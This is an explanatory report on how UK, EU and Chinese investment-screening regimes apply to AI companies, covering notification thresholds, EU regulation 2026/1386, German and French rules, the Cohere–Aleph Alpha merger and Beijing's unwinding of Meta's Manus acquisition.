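A buyer needs approval before it takes certain stakes in a company that does specified work in any of 17 sectors. AI is one of the sectors listed in the UK government's guide for buyers, *National Security and Investment Act*. The others are defence, energy, transport, communications, civil nuclear work, satellites and space, data infrastructure, advanced materials, robotics, computing hardware, quantum technology, synthetic biology, cryptographic authentication, military and dual-use goods, important suppliers to the government, and important suppliers to the emergency services.

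The duty applies when a buyer's shares or votes rise above 25%, rise above 50%, or reach 75%. It also applies if the buyer gains enough votes to pass or block a class of shareholder resolution on its own. An investor that goes from 26% to 49% crosses none of these thresholds.

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities)* (2021) regulations cover an acquired company only if it carries on the sensitive activity in the United Kingdom, but the company does not have to be British. An American fund that bought 30% of an American lab with a research team in London might therefore need British approval.

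The government can also "call in" a deal that did not require notification, which opens a full review. Katten's *National Security Meets Investment* explains that this power covers deals that give someone "material influence" over a company's policy, or rights to use or control an asset. Software, algorithms and trade secrets can be assets under the Act, so the government could probably review a licence to run a lab's model weights, even if no shares changed hands. The University of Liverpool's *Mandatory or voluntary notification* tells researchers that they may choose whether to notify the government of a transfer of intellectual property, but that it might later block or reverse a transfer they did not notify.

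British rules are more lenient than American ones on small stakes. CFIUS can review a 3% stake in a sensitive lab if it comes with an observer seat. In Britain the same stake would need no approval, and the government could review it only if it gave the investor material influence.

### Deadlines and penalties

Officials have 30 working days from when they accept a notification as complete to clear the deal or call it in. They took an average of 11 working days to accept compulsory notifications in the year to March 2026, up from seven the year before, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026).

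A call-in starts another review period of 30 working days, which officials can extend by 45, or by more if the buyer agrees. Reviews that ended in an order took an average of 69 working days after the call-in. A lab could therefore wait about five months for an investment that is allowed with conditions.

The government can call in a deal up to five years after it closes, unless it closed before November 12, 2020. Buyers who failed to notify a deal when required can ask the government to validate it afterwards. Otherwise they risk a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026).

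Officials found 42 possible cases of this offence in 2025–26. They accepted promises of better behaviour instead of issuing fines, and nobody has paid a penalty for failing to notify since the Act began. The risk of a void deal is probably a stronger deterrent, because an investor that does not legally own its shares would have trouble voting or selling them.

### British buyers

The British Act applies to every buyer, so a minister can impose conditions even when one British company buys another. CFIUS can act only when there is a foreign investor. The difference matters for a lab with only domestic owners, because most of the American instruments barely apply to it.

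Domestic buyers are worth reviewing because a British company may be spending a foreign state's money, and even a purely British owner may close a factory or stop supplying the armed forces. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the London defence research institute RUSI, describes a 2025 order that required the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience to keep manufacturing in the UK and supplying from the UK. It finds similar concerns behind a 2022 order on the British private equity firm Epiris's purchase of Sepura, which makes radios for the emergency services.

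Five of the nine orders in 2025–26 involved buyers associated with the UK. One deal can have buyers from several countries, so the figures do not show how many of the five involved only UK-associated buyers.

Ministers can intervene under the Act only when there is a deal to review. If the founders of a British lab keep their shares and license nothing, ministers cannot use the Act to control which models the lab trains or how it tests them.

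### What counts as artificial intelligence

*Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence*, part of the sector regulations, defines AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to do three things in pursuit of an objective:

- perceive environments through data;
- interpret data with automated processing that is meant to approximate cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, learning or planning;
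- make recommendations, predictions or decisions.

Nearly all machine learning fits this definition, but a second test narrows which companies are covered. The company must research AI, or develop or produce something that uses AI, for at least one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security.

| Company | Does a buyer need approval? | Why |
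|---|---|---|
| Develops facial recognition | Yes | It identifies people |
| Develops software that finds security flaws | Yes | The official guide lists "vulnerability discovery" under cyber security |
| Develops self-driving cars | Yes | The guide lists them under advanced robotics |
| Builds an image classifier into its own stock-control software | Probably | It develops software that uses AI to identify objects |
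| Develops a model that only composes music | No | It serves none of the three purposes |
| Develops general-purpose models | Probably | Its models recognise images and speech and can find security flaws |

The last case matters most and is the least certain. Coverage under the regulations depends on the purpose of a company's work, but a frontier lab trains one model for thousands of purposes. A lab that sells a security product is clearly covered, while one that sold only a writing assistant could argue that it is not, even if the underlying model was very good at hacking. A cautious buyer would notify the government anyway, because failing to notify a covered deal could make it void.

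The definition of AI also covers some ordinary products. The official guide excludes automated parking in cars from advanced robotics because it is too common, but lists "automated vehicle parking systems" as an example of AI that identifies objects.

### The unfinished revision

The government consulted on new definitions from July 22 to October 14, 2025. For AI, it proposed dropping companies that only use off-the-shelf AI in their internal processes. It also proposed adding companies that develop AI systems if the work creates or improves AI capabilities, speeds up computation, or produces technology that consumers cannot get. This would cover frontier labs much more directly than the current list of purposes does.

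The government published its response in March 2026 as the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*. Of the 41 respondents, 25 commented on AI. They broadly welcomed the changes, but some thought the draft would still cover routine, low-risk business. Some wanted a threshold based on computing power, which would have given labs a clear number to check.

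The government agreed to exclude routine business use of AI, use of licensed third-party systems, and certain routine modifications and tests. It said it would focus on companies that create or modify AI systems. It did not announce a computing threshold.

The draft also covered companies that test AI systems. Some respondents suggested limiting this to sensitive work, such as safety and security testing of frontier models. The government promised to reconsider which tests mattered to national security. Depending on the final wording, a buyer might need approval to take over a company that tests labs' models for dangerous abilities.

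RUSI reported in late September 2026 that the changes still needed secondary legislation to become law. The 2021 definition remains in force until new regulations take effect, according to the UK government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*.

The practical difference may be small. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the government expected its original AI proposal to reduce compulsory notifications by one to ten a year. There were 1,135 such notifications across all sectors in 2025–26.

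### The latest figures

The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) gives the main totals for the year to March 2026. The table adds earlier years and the AI figures from Baker McKenzie and RUSI.

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications reviewed | 847 | 1,079 | 1,220 |
| Share of these called in | 4.4% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
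| Final orders | 5 | 17 | 9 |
| Deals blocked | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AI's share of all call-ins | 15% | 21% | 7% |

The government received 1,324 notifications in 2025–26, 16% more than the year before. It called in 60 deals, including six that nobody had notified. By Baker McKenzie's count, three of those six ended in a final order. Officials call in deals that nobody has notified because they look risky, so the high rate of final orders does not prove that the government punishes buyers for not notifying.

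AI's share of call-ins fell from 21% to 7% (about four deals), and none of the nine final orders was in the AI sector. The fall is hard to interpret because the numbers are small and one deal can count under several sectors. Data infrastructure rose from 11% to 30% of call-ins over the same year and accounted for three of the final orders. Baker McKenzie suggests that the government's interest in data centres may explain the rise. If so, officials may be reviewing more deals involving data centres and fewer involving AI developers.

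The Cabinet Office says the Act applies equally to buyers of any origin. Chinese investors were involved in 2% of accepted notifications but 30% of call-ins and three of the nine final orders. Officials could still be judging each case on its risks, if they think Chinese deals are riskier on average. Given these figures, a Chinese investor in a British AI company should expect a full review.

### The University of Manchester's licence

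The first deal the government blocked under the Act was the University of Manchester's plan to license its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision-sensing technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company. Cameras usually send each picture to a separate processor, but SCAMP chips process it inside the sensor, which saves time and power and could be useful in a small drone or robot.

The licence would have let the company develop, manufacture and sell products that used the technology. In July 2022 the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, prohibited it. According to the short published notice, he did so because the technology had both civil and military uses and could help to build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten British security.

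The government issued the order before the technology was transferred, when such a ban works best. The order could not undo what the university's researchers had already published, but it kept the company from getting a licence to manufacture the chips. The government could use the same power to stop a lab from licensing its model weights abroad, but only if officials heard about the plan in time. This is a serious weakness, because nobody has to notify them of such a licence.

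The one deal the government blocked in 2025–26 was also a transfer of assets. Versarien, a British graphene company, had agreed to transfer physical and intangible assets to a planned joint venture with a Chinese materials company.

### Complaints and replies

*Why Westminster Must Reconsider the UK's New Foreign Investment Review Framework*, an early critique from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argued that the Act was too broad and would burden many harmless investments. The government responds that it clears 95.6% of notified deals without further action. That is a good response on outcomes, but those buyers still had to file and wait for clearance.

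Other critics want ministers to have less discretion. The Tony Blair Institute's *Transparency, Accountability, Predictability* calls for an annual assessment of national security to guide officials, and for steps to "depoliticise sensitive decisions". RUSI adds that as ministers' idea of sovereignty changes, so will the companies they consider too important to leave alone. The minister responsible for the decisions can also change quickly. Darren Jones presented the annual report on July 14, 2026, and six days later the government announced that Louise Haigh would take over the decisions.

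The government replies that investors understand the system better than they used to. In its 2025 consultation, 78% of respondents said they knew what made a call-in or an order more likely, up from 63% in 2023. But only 36 people and organisations answered through the online portal, and 39% of them were law firms, so the results are weak evidence of whether an ordinary start-up understands the rules.

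The government still publishes little about the reasons for its decisions. It must publish a notice when it makes a final order, but it has no duty to publish anything about a deal before then, according to the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). The count of orders also leaves out deals that the parties abandoned because officials resisted them. Separately, TheCityUK, which represents the finance industry, asks the government to remove criminal sanctions in *Foreign direct investment and national security regimes*.

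### Challenges in court

A company normally has 28 days to ask the High Court to review a final order. The first challenge to reach a full judgment came from LetterOne, an investment group whose founders include Russian businessmen under sanctions. In December 2022 the government ordered it to sell Upp, a small broadband company in eastern England. LetterOne argued that the order was disproportionate and the procedure unfair.

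The court rejected LetterOne's challenge in November 2024 and upheld the forced sale, giving ministers wide latitude to judge risks to national security. LetterOne won nothing, unlike Ralls, which gained the right to see the unclassified evidence when it sued over its wind farms in the United States. LetterOne's case concerned broadband cables, but a court would probably be at least as reluctant to question a minister's judgment about what a foreign company could do with an AI model.

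## How far does European Union investment screening reach AI firms?

Each of the European Union's 27 member states reviews investments in its own territory, while the other states and the European Commission, the EU's executive, may only comment. The EU has no equivalent of the British minister who decides on investments across the whole country. The EU treaties leave national security to each state, so a foreign buyer of Mistral, France's leading AI developer, would have to satisfy the French government.

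### The 2019 regulation and its replacement

The first EU-wide law on investment screening, Regulation 2019/452, mainly set up a way to share information. A state reviewing an investment told the other states and the Commission about it. The state had to give their concerns "due consideration" and then made its own decision.

The EU's investment screening law did not require member states to screen investments, and 14 had no screening system in April 2019, according to Mondaq. The sectors covered varied among the other states, and some let buyers complete a deal before officials had cleared it. The law also covered only investments made directly from outside the EU, so a foreign-owned company based in one member state could generally buy a company in another without the law applying.

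The Commission proposed a replacement for the 2019 regulation in January 2024. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on a text in December 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) was adopted on June 17, 2026, and entered into force on July 16, but most of it applies only from January 17, 2028. Until then the 2019 regulation remains in use, and it will still govern direct investments that are complete or under review on that date.

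From 2028, every EU member state must screen investments, and buyers will need approval before completing deals in certain sensitive fields. Officials will have 45 calendar days for an initial review and can then open a longer investigation. If an investor fails to file a deal that needed approval, the state must be able to review it for at least 24 months after completion.

All 27 EU states now have a screening system, according to 高's *欧盟外资审查新规生效，中企出海要过几道关* (2026), a report for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. The last was Cyprus, whose law took effect on April 2, 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation Reaches the Finish Line* (2026). The duty to have a system will therefore change little by itself. The list of fields that every state must cover matters more.

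States will have to tell each other about a deal in those fields if the investor is controlled by a foreign government, is under EU sanctions, or has seriously broken earlier conditions. Other states then normally have 20 days to comment, and the Commission has 30 days to give an opinion. The state in charge must usually wait for these responses and later explain in writing how far it followed them, but it can still approve a deal that the Commission and all the other states oppose.

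Parliament wanted to go further and voted in May 2025 to let the Commission intervene when states disagreed about a deal, but the final text was, in Mondaq's reading, closer to what national governments wanted.

### Which AI companies every state must cover

The new regulation borrows its categories from the EU's AI Act. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The AI Act puts the most capable of these models in a class with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. From 2028, a foreign investor will need approval for a company that researches or develops either of the following:

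- general-purpose models with systemic risk, or AI systems based on them;
- other general-purpose models, or systems based on them, that are suitable for developing space or defence applications.

Frontier labs clearly fall under the first category. Its definition is simpler than the current British one, which depends on what a company's AI is for.

The words "based on" could bring in many smaller companies. Read literally, they cover a start-up that builds a legal assistant on another company's frontier model, even if it has no access to the model weights. But a company that develops specialised facial recognition without a general-purpose model falls outside both AI categories. It might still need approval if its product is on the EU's list of dual-use goods, and member states can cover more AI companies than the minimum.

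The regulation sets no minimum shareholding. An investment counts if it gives the foreign investor "effective participation in the management or control" of the company, and purely financial holdings do not. According to the preamble, such participation can come from votes, board seats or contracts, "including leverage resulting from supplier relationships". An American chipmaker's small stake in a European lab could therefore count if the lab also depended on its chips. CFIUS's tests for small stakes largely miss this kind of influence, but the EU test makes it harder for investors to predict which deals qualify.

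Member states do not have to require approval for greenfield investments, such as a new Chinese research office in Munich. Germany may do so anyway. Its economics ministry has considered extending screening to greenfield projects, licences and research collaborations, according to Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026).

If a state finds that a deal is likely to harm security or public order, it must impose conditions or block the deal. It may block the deal only if nothing else would be adequate. The conditions can change the company's governance, limit the investor's votes or access to technology, guarantee supply to a particular customer, or keep certain data in the EU. Most of them resemble terms in American mitigation agreements.

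### Foreign owners with European subsidiaries

In July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited states' power to restrict purchases by foreign-owned companies based in the EU. Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian company, had tried to buy a Hungarian quarry business that produced gravel, sand and clay. Xella's owners were companies in Germany and Luxembourg, with a Bermudan company above them. Hungary blocked the purchase because of this foreign ownership.

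The court held that the 2019 regulation did not cover a purchase by an EU company merely because a foreign company controlled the buyer. The regulation did cover artificial arrangements meant to evade screening. Hungary's decision therefore had to respect freedom of establishment, the treaty right of EU companies to do business in other member states. A government can restrict that right on security grounds only if it faces a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The court found that the local supply of building materials did not qualify as such an interest.

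The new regulation reverses the first part of the ruling. It covers investments by any EU company that a foreign investor directly or indirectly controls, because the foreign owner can exert the same influence through its subsidiary. If an American company buys a French lab through its Irish subsidiary, it will need approval as if it had bought the lab directly.

However, a regulation cannot override the EU treaties, which the court has also used to strike down several governments' golden shares. The new regulation's preamble repeats the court's requirement that there be a serious threat. A government could probably show such a threat more easily for a frontier lab than for a gravel pit, but it would need evidence about the particular deal.

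### French and German law

Until 2028 an AI company's protection depends almost entirely on national law, and France and Germany define sensitive AI quite differently.

| | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| AI work covered | Research and development on AI intended for a listed sensitive activity, such as defence or critical infrastructure | Self-improving AI products usable for cyberattacks, impersonation to spread disinformation, or some kinds of surveillance |
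| When a non-EU investor needs approval | It gains control or passes 25% of the votes (10% in a listed company) | It reaches 20% of the votes |
| Investors from inside the EU | Need approval to gain control, but not for a minority stake | Generally exempt, except for defence companies |
| Typical conditions | Keep the work and know-how in France; change the governance; sell a sensitive part of the business | Keep supplying certain customers; protect know-how; restrict the investor's access |

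The French definition depends on how a developer intends its research to be used, while the German one depends on what a product could do. A general-purpose model that can write malware might fall under the German rule even if its developer sells it only for office work.

Germany's threshold for reviewing a stake in an AI firm is 20%. The general threshold is 25%, and the threshold for some sensitive deals is 10%, according to Seeliger, Barth and colleagues (2026) in *Merger Control 2026*. German officials can also review a smaller stake if board seats, vetoes or information rights give the investor comparable influence. The economics ministry can ban a deal if the cabinet approves the ban, and it can appoint a trustee to unwind a deal that has closed.

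Like Britain, both countries are more lenient than the United States on small stakes that come with technical access. An American fund could buy 5% of a French lab and receive its technical reports without needing approval.

### How often states intervene

Member states handled more than 3,000 investment screening cases in 2024. They attached conditions to roughly a tenth of the deals they decided on and blocked about 1%, according to the European Commission's *Fifth Annual Report on the screening of foreign direct investments* (2025). The sixth report, which InfoEUROPA's *Sexto informe inversiones extranjeras directas en la Unión* (2026) dates to October 14, 2026, has newer figures.

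States shared only some of these cases with each other, 477 in 2024 and 488 in 2023 according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2025). The published categories do not show how many involved AI developers. Digital Policy Alert reports that AI and quantum technology both came under "other critical technologies", which made up 26% of the critical-technology cases that went to a detailed review.

The share of investments approved with conditions also varies widely between countries. In 2024 France attached conditions to about half of the investments it approved, a far higher share than in the EU as a whole. France may be stricter, or its narrower rules may bring fewer harmless deals under review.

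Germany received 339 notifications in 2025, a record and about 30% more than the year before, according to Dechert. American investors made about 47% of them. The ministry cleared 41% within 30 days and nearly three quarters within 40, although it has two months for a first review.

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

The planned merger of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, with Aleph Alpha, a German one, is a useful test of these rules. The companies announced it in April 2026 and signed a final agreement on September 16, still subject to regulatory approval (Potter, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, 2026). Cohere's shareholders were to receive about 90% of the combined company, reportedly valued at around $20 billion (Tech.eu, *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere*, 2026).

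Cohere is a non-EU company and is buying all of Aleph Alpha, so it exceeds every German threshold. It is less certain that Cohere must file, because Aleph Alpha's software might not fall under the German definition of sensitive AI. Mukherjee and Ersen reported for Reuters that Aleph Alpha, once Germany's answer to OpenAI, had given up large language models for specialised business software. The ministry could still review the deal under its general 25% rule.

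Aleph Alpha's customers may matter more in an investment review than its technology. It has contracts with Germany's digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg, and both companies sell to defence clients, according to The Decoder. In January 2026 the German defence ministry published its criteria for advising on such reviews, which include whether the company supplies the armed forces and where its decision-makers are based, according to Dechert.

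In April, Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* said only that the plan needed approval from shareholders and "competent authorities". No German screening filing, decision or condition appears to be public. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the ministry does not normally publish its clearances.

The German government reportedly backed the merger and wanted to become a key customer (heise, *A political marriage?*). It therefore has little reason to block the deal, but it could use a review to secure supply or keep know-how in Germany. Cohere (2026) has promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Germany could enforce that promise only if it were part of a government contract or a formal condition of approval.

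The new regulation would probably cover a deal like the merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha after January 2028, provided the target's software ran on general-purpose models and suited defence work. Germany might also have to inform the other member states, because the regulation treats "significant funding" as one way a foreign government can control an investor. A consortium backed by the Canadian government was considering a further $3 billion investment, according to ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026). The other states could object, but Germany would still make the decision.

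Mistral's funding shows that large investments in an AI firm can need no approval. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought about 11% of Mistral for €1.3 billion. France does not screen minority stakes held by EU investors, and the new regulation will not cover them either unless a non-EU investor controls the buyer. A year later Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). That round represented at most about 14% of the company, so a new investor could hardly have reached France's 25% threshold through it.

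### Easy entry points and scarce capital

Critics of national screening argue that investors can choose the state with the weakest rules. The European Parliament and Council accept that some problematic investors used states without screening "as a gateway into the internal market". The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) writes that "substantial differentiation will remain" even under the new regulation.

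Differences between member states' screening rules matter less for frontier labs than for most companies. Someone who wants Mistral's model weights has to deal with France, whatever the rules are in Cyprus. An investor looking for a small AI start-up or a cloud provider has more choice, since many countries have one that would do.

A more serious problem is that the state in charge may be too willing to approve the deal, because it gains the jobs and the investment, while a leaked model could harm all 27 states. Under the new regulation, other states that object will at least receive written reasons, but these are confidential, so public pressure is unlikely to make up for the lack of a veto.

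The opposite objection is that giving the Commission the final decision would scare off capital that European labs badly need. Foreign investors' holdings in the EU fell by 2.8% in 2025 to €6.99 trillion and have declined since 2022, according to The Brussels Times' *EU investors pull €220b from global markets as foreign investment dwindles* (2026). But those figures don't show that screening caused the decline, and American investors made many filings in Germany in 2025. States also block very few deals, though it is impossible to count the investors who were deterred from trying.

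Central control could make investing easier if it replaced several national reviews with one. Laurent Bougard, a partner at Freshfields, said that companies now often have to deal with authorities in more than one state. Parliament's plan would have kept the national reviews and let the Commission intervene as well. For a lab that needs several billion euros quickly, the extra uncertainty would have been a drawback even if the Commission seldom used the power.

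## How does China control the sale, listing and relocation of its AI firms?

China reviews foreign investment in its AI companies, as European governments do, but it also controls what the companies take out of the country, including their technology, their data and sometimes their founders. Several agencies hold separate powers, and any one of them can stop a deal that the others have accepted.

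The most important case so far is Manus, a start-up that moved from China to Singapore. It makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Meta bought Manus in December 2025, and Beijing made Meta give it up.

### The separate approvals

| Control | Main authority | Legal source | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-investment security review | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), with the commerce ministry | Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021 | A foreign investor gains actual control of a company in a sensitive field, such as important information technology, or invests in the defence industry at all |
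| Technology-export licence | Commerce ministry | Foreign Trade Law, technology-export regulations and a catalogue of restricted technologies | A company transfers a listed technology abroad, whether by sale, licence, investment or technical cooperation |
| Overseas-listing filing | China Securities Regulatory Commission | Trial measures in force since March 2023 | A company with mainly Chinese business applies to list outside the mainland |
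| Data-security review | Cyberspace Administration of China | Cybersecurity Review Measures, revised in 2022 | A platform with personal data on more than a million users seeks a foreign listing, or its data handling may affect national security |
| Exit ban | Border police, on the decision of a court or government department | Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012 | A person is a criminal suspect, is involved in an unsettled civil case, or might endanger national security by leaving |

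The NDRC is China's main economic planning agency. Under its rules, as under American ones, an investor can have control without a majority if it has a major influence on a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. Officials have 15 working days to decide whether a deal needs a review and 30 more for an ordinary review. A special review takes another 60, which they can extend. If they prohibit a deal that has already closed, the parties must dispose of the shares or assets and return to the position before the deal. The Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final, so an investor has little prospect of even the limited procedural rights that Ralls won in the United States.

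The export catalogue lists technologies as either prohibited or restricted. A company that wants to export a restricted technology needs permission before it starts serious negotiations and a licence once it has signed the contract. Transfers within a corporate group can also count as exports, such as when a founder sends restricted source code from a Beijing office to the group's new company in Singapore.

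A company that applies to list on an overseas stock exchange must file with China's securities regulator within three working days of applying. This rule still applies when the parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands if at least half of the group's revenue, profit or assets comes from mainland businesses and its managers or main operations are mostly in China.

Sending data abroad can require a separate security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, for example if a company transfers personal data on more than a million people. An AI company that moves its servers to Singapore could need this assessment even if its owners stay the same.

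### The algorithm rule and TikTok

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and Microsoft and Oracle were among the companies that wanted to buy it. On August 28, during the sale talks, China's commerce and science ministries revised the export catalogue for the first time since 2008. They added technology for pushing personalised information to users based on data analysis, which fits TikTok's recommendation algorithm. They also added some AI interfaces that recognise speech and interpret what a user wants.

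These technologies went on the restricted list, so ByteDance could still sell TikTok but needed a Chinese licence to hand over the algorithm. Beijing could therefore block the transfer of the part of the business that buyers wanted most. In September, ByteDance turned down Microsoft and proposed a partnership with Oracle and Walmart in which it would keep the algorithm, but that deal never closed.

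The export rule probably shaped the terms of the Oracle deal, but the deal failed partly because American courts had blocked some of the campaign against TikTok and Trump lost the election that November. The rule still applied in 2026, when ByteDance gave up its majority in TikTok's American business and needed China's consent to let the new joint venture use the algorithm.

### From Wuhan to Singapore to Meta

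Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, was a Chinese start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It was founded in 2022, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It launched Manus in March 2025. A month later, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a funding round that valued the company at about $500 million (Caixin, 2025).

In the summer of 2025, Manus AI moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Its founders, Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao, also refused investment offers from local governments in China, according to The Decoder's *Meta pays $3 billion for Manus AI* (2025). State shareholdings in Chinese technology companies are often small but can carry special rights.

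Meta completed its purchase of Manus on December 29, 2025. Caixin put the price at around $2 billion, while The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report of $2.5 billion plus a $500 million pool to retain employees. Meta said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its services and operations in China, according to Fortune (2025).

Meta evidently meant these promises for Washington, where Chinese ownership was the problem. They could only make the deal look worse to Beijing, because a product that Chinese engineers had developed would leave China completely and belong to an American company.

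### The order to unwind

Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong said on January 8, 2026, that officials would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese law on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. In March the authorities barred two of Manus's three founders from leaving China. Barchart, a website for investors, reported the ban but did not give its legal basis.

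On April 27, the NDRC said in a one-line statement that it would "prohibit foreign investment in ..." and ordered the parties to withdraw from Meta's acquisition of the company (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

The commerce ministry had started with exports, but the foreign-investment review mechanism issued the ban, as China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) confirms. The investment review was more convenient for Beijing than an export case, in which officials would have had to identify a listed technology and show that it had left China without a licence. An investment review requires only a finding about national security, and it includes an explicit power to reverse a completed deal.

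Meta and Manus had to find a buyer. In May, Manus's founders were considering raising about $1 billion from outside investors to buy the company back at a valuation of at least $2 billion, according to Reuters' *China’s Manus founders seek $1 billion to undo Meta takeover* (2026). The original investors took a larger role instead, and by June 19 the venture capital firms HSG and ZhenFund and the Chinese internet company Tencent had joined a $2 billion buyback, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

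Meta had meanwhile begun to separate the two businesses. The Business Times reported in *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) that Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems from the start of June. Meta also told its own employees to phase out their use of Manus, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026).

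Manus announced on August 11 that it would soon be independent again, and it formally resumed independent operations on September 1 with its founders still in charge.

The reversal was complete about four months after the order. By comparison, Suirui was still fighting President Trump's order to sell Jupiter Systems more than a year after he issued it.

### Who owns Manus now

Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reports, citing a person close to Manus, that Tencent is the company's largest shareholder. Tencent took over the stake of Benchmark, which was the largest shareholder before the Meta deal and did not join the buyback. ZhenFund and HSG took part, and the group paid $2 billion.

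On October 8 the parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a new round, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also invested. The exact stakes are not public, but Tencent was expected to be the largest single shareholder without having control, according to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Tencent Eyes Largest Individual Stake in Manus*.

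A Chinese security review is supposed to restore the situation that existed before the investment. In this case the result favoured Beijing more than a return to that situation would have, because a Chinese company replaced an American one as the largest shareholder.

Entrepreneur Asia Pacific expected Manus to stay in Singapore, but The Business Times reported in June that the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. Incorporation there would remove most of the doubt about whether Chinese law applied to any later sale.

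The buyers also seem to have got a good price. Manus had annualised revenue of about $100 million in mid-December 2025, according to Caixin, and Sacra's company profile *Manus* puts its 2026 revenue at $450 million. The two figures may measure slightly different things, but if they are roughly right, Meta sold a much larger business for about what it had paid.

### Data and code

Manus said in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete data that certain users had generated since December 29, the day Meta bought the company. The deletion ran from August 23 to August 24. Affected users could back up their data beforehand and restore it from August 25. Manus said it had to delete the data to comply with rules in unnamed "specific jurisdictions", and that it stores its data in the United States and Singapore.

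Users could put the same data back two days later, so the aim was probably to make a clean break with the period of Meta's ownership rather than to destroy the information.

The notice does not mention source code. Meta owned Manus for five months before Meta put up the barrier between their systems, which was long enough for its engineers to study how the product worked. Forced sales under CFIUS have the same weakness, because the buyer can study the technology before it has to sell. Beijing did better at keeping the team and the business out of American control than at protecting the technology.

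### How Beijing reached a Singapore company

According to *Meta's Manus Mess*, an article on the investor site MarketBeat, China claimed authority over the sale because Manus had begun in China. MarketBeat doubts that Meta and Manus strictly had to obey. The NDRC's single sentence did not settle whether they did.

The investment-review measures apply to direct and indirect foreign investment inside China. They could cover Meta's purchase of Manus if Manus's group still had subsidiaries, staff or intellectual property on the mainland at the time. Meta's promise to end Manus's operations in China suggests that some remained.

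The export rules, as changed for TikTok in 2020, gave Beijing another argument. Caixin's April article includes an AI-generated summary of several lawyers' views. Jason Jia of the Zhong Lun law firm said that Manus's personalised information and its learning of user preferences were restricted technologies. Zhan Kai of Yuanda Partners thought that its methods for understanding a user's intent, planning and using software tools might also be restricted, although Manus had no foundation model of its own. On this view, Manus may have broken the rules when it moved its code to Singapore, months before Meta made an offer. Jia acknowledged that this would be hard to prove.

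Beijing never had to prove its case, because it had other ways to make the parties comply. Two founders could not leave China. The original investors who arranged the buyback, especially Tencent, had far more business in China than they had at stake in Manus. Meta's apps are blocked in China, but it earned about $18 billion in 2024, roughly a tenth of its revenue, from advertising sold to Chinese companies that want customers abroad.

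The deal was small by comparison. Meta's quarterly revenue was $56.31 billion, according to Barchart, so the $2 billion price was little more than three days' sales, and Meta got about that much back. We can only infer that Meta weighed its Chinese advertising against the deal, but it had very little reason to challenge the order in court.

The same pressure might not work in other cases. The exit bans depended on the founders being in China in March. A buyer such as OpenAI, which does not offer its services in China, would have had less to lose by refusing.

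### Listing in Hong Kong

Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, began trading on the Hong Kong stock exchange on January 8, the day the commerce ministry announced its inquiry into Manus. MiniMax, a Shanghai rival, listed the next day. Zhipu raised about HK$4.3 billion (roughly $560 million) and MiniMax about HK$4.8 billion (roughly $620 million).

Foreigners could buy shares in both companies, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority was among the investors that committed in advance to MiniMax's offering. MiniMax's parent is registered in the Cayman Islands, and most of its revenue comes from outside mainland China. So Beijing does not object to every AI company with a foreign parent, foreign shareholders or foreign customers.

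One foreign company bought all of Manus, along with its staff and technology. Zhipu and MiniMax instead listed their shares, and a listing spreads minority stakes among many investors and leaves the existing managers in charge. The two also went through the securities regulator's filing procedure before selling any shares, whereas officials announced their inquiry into Manus after the sale had closed.

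Hong Kong has another advantage over New York. Platforms with more than a million users must undergo a data-security review to list in a foreign country, but Chinese regulators do not count Hong Kong as one. They can still open a review if they think a Hong Kong listing threatens national security.

### Closer scrutiny of foreign capital

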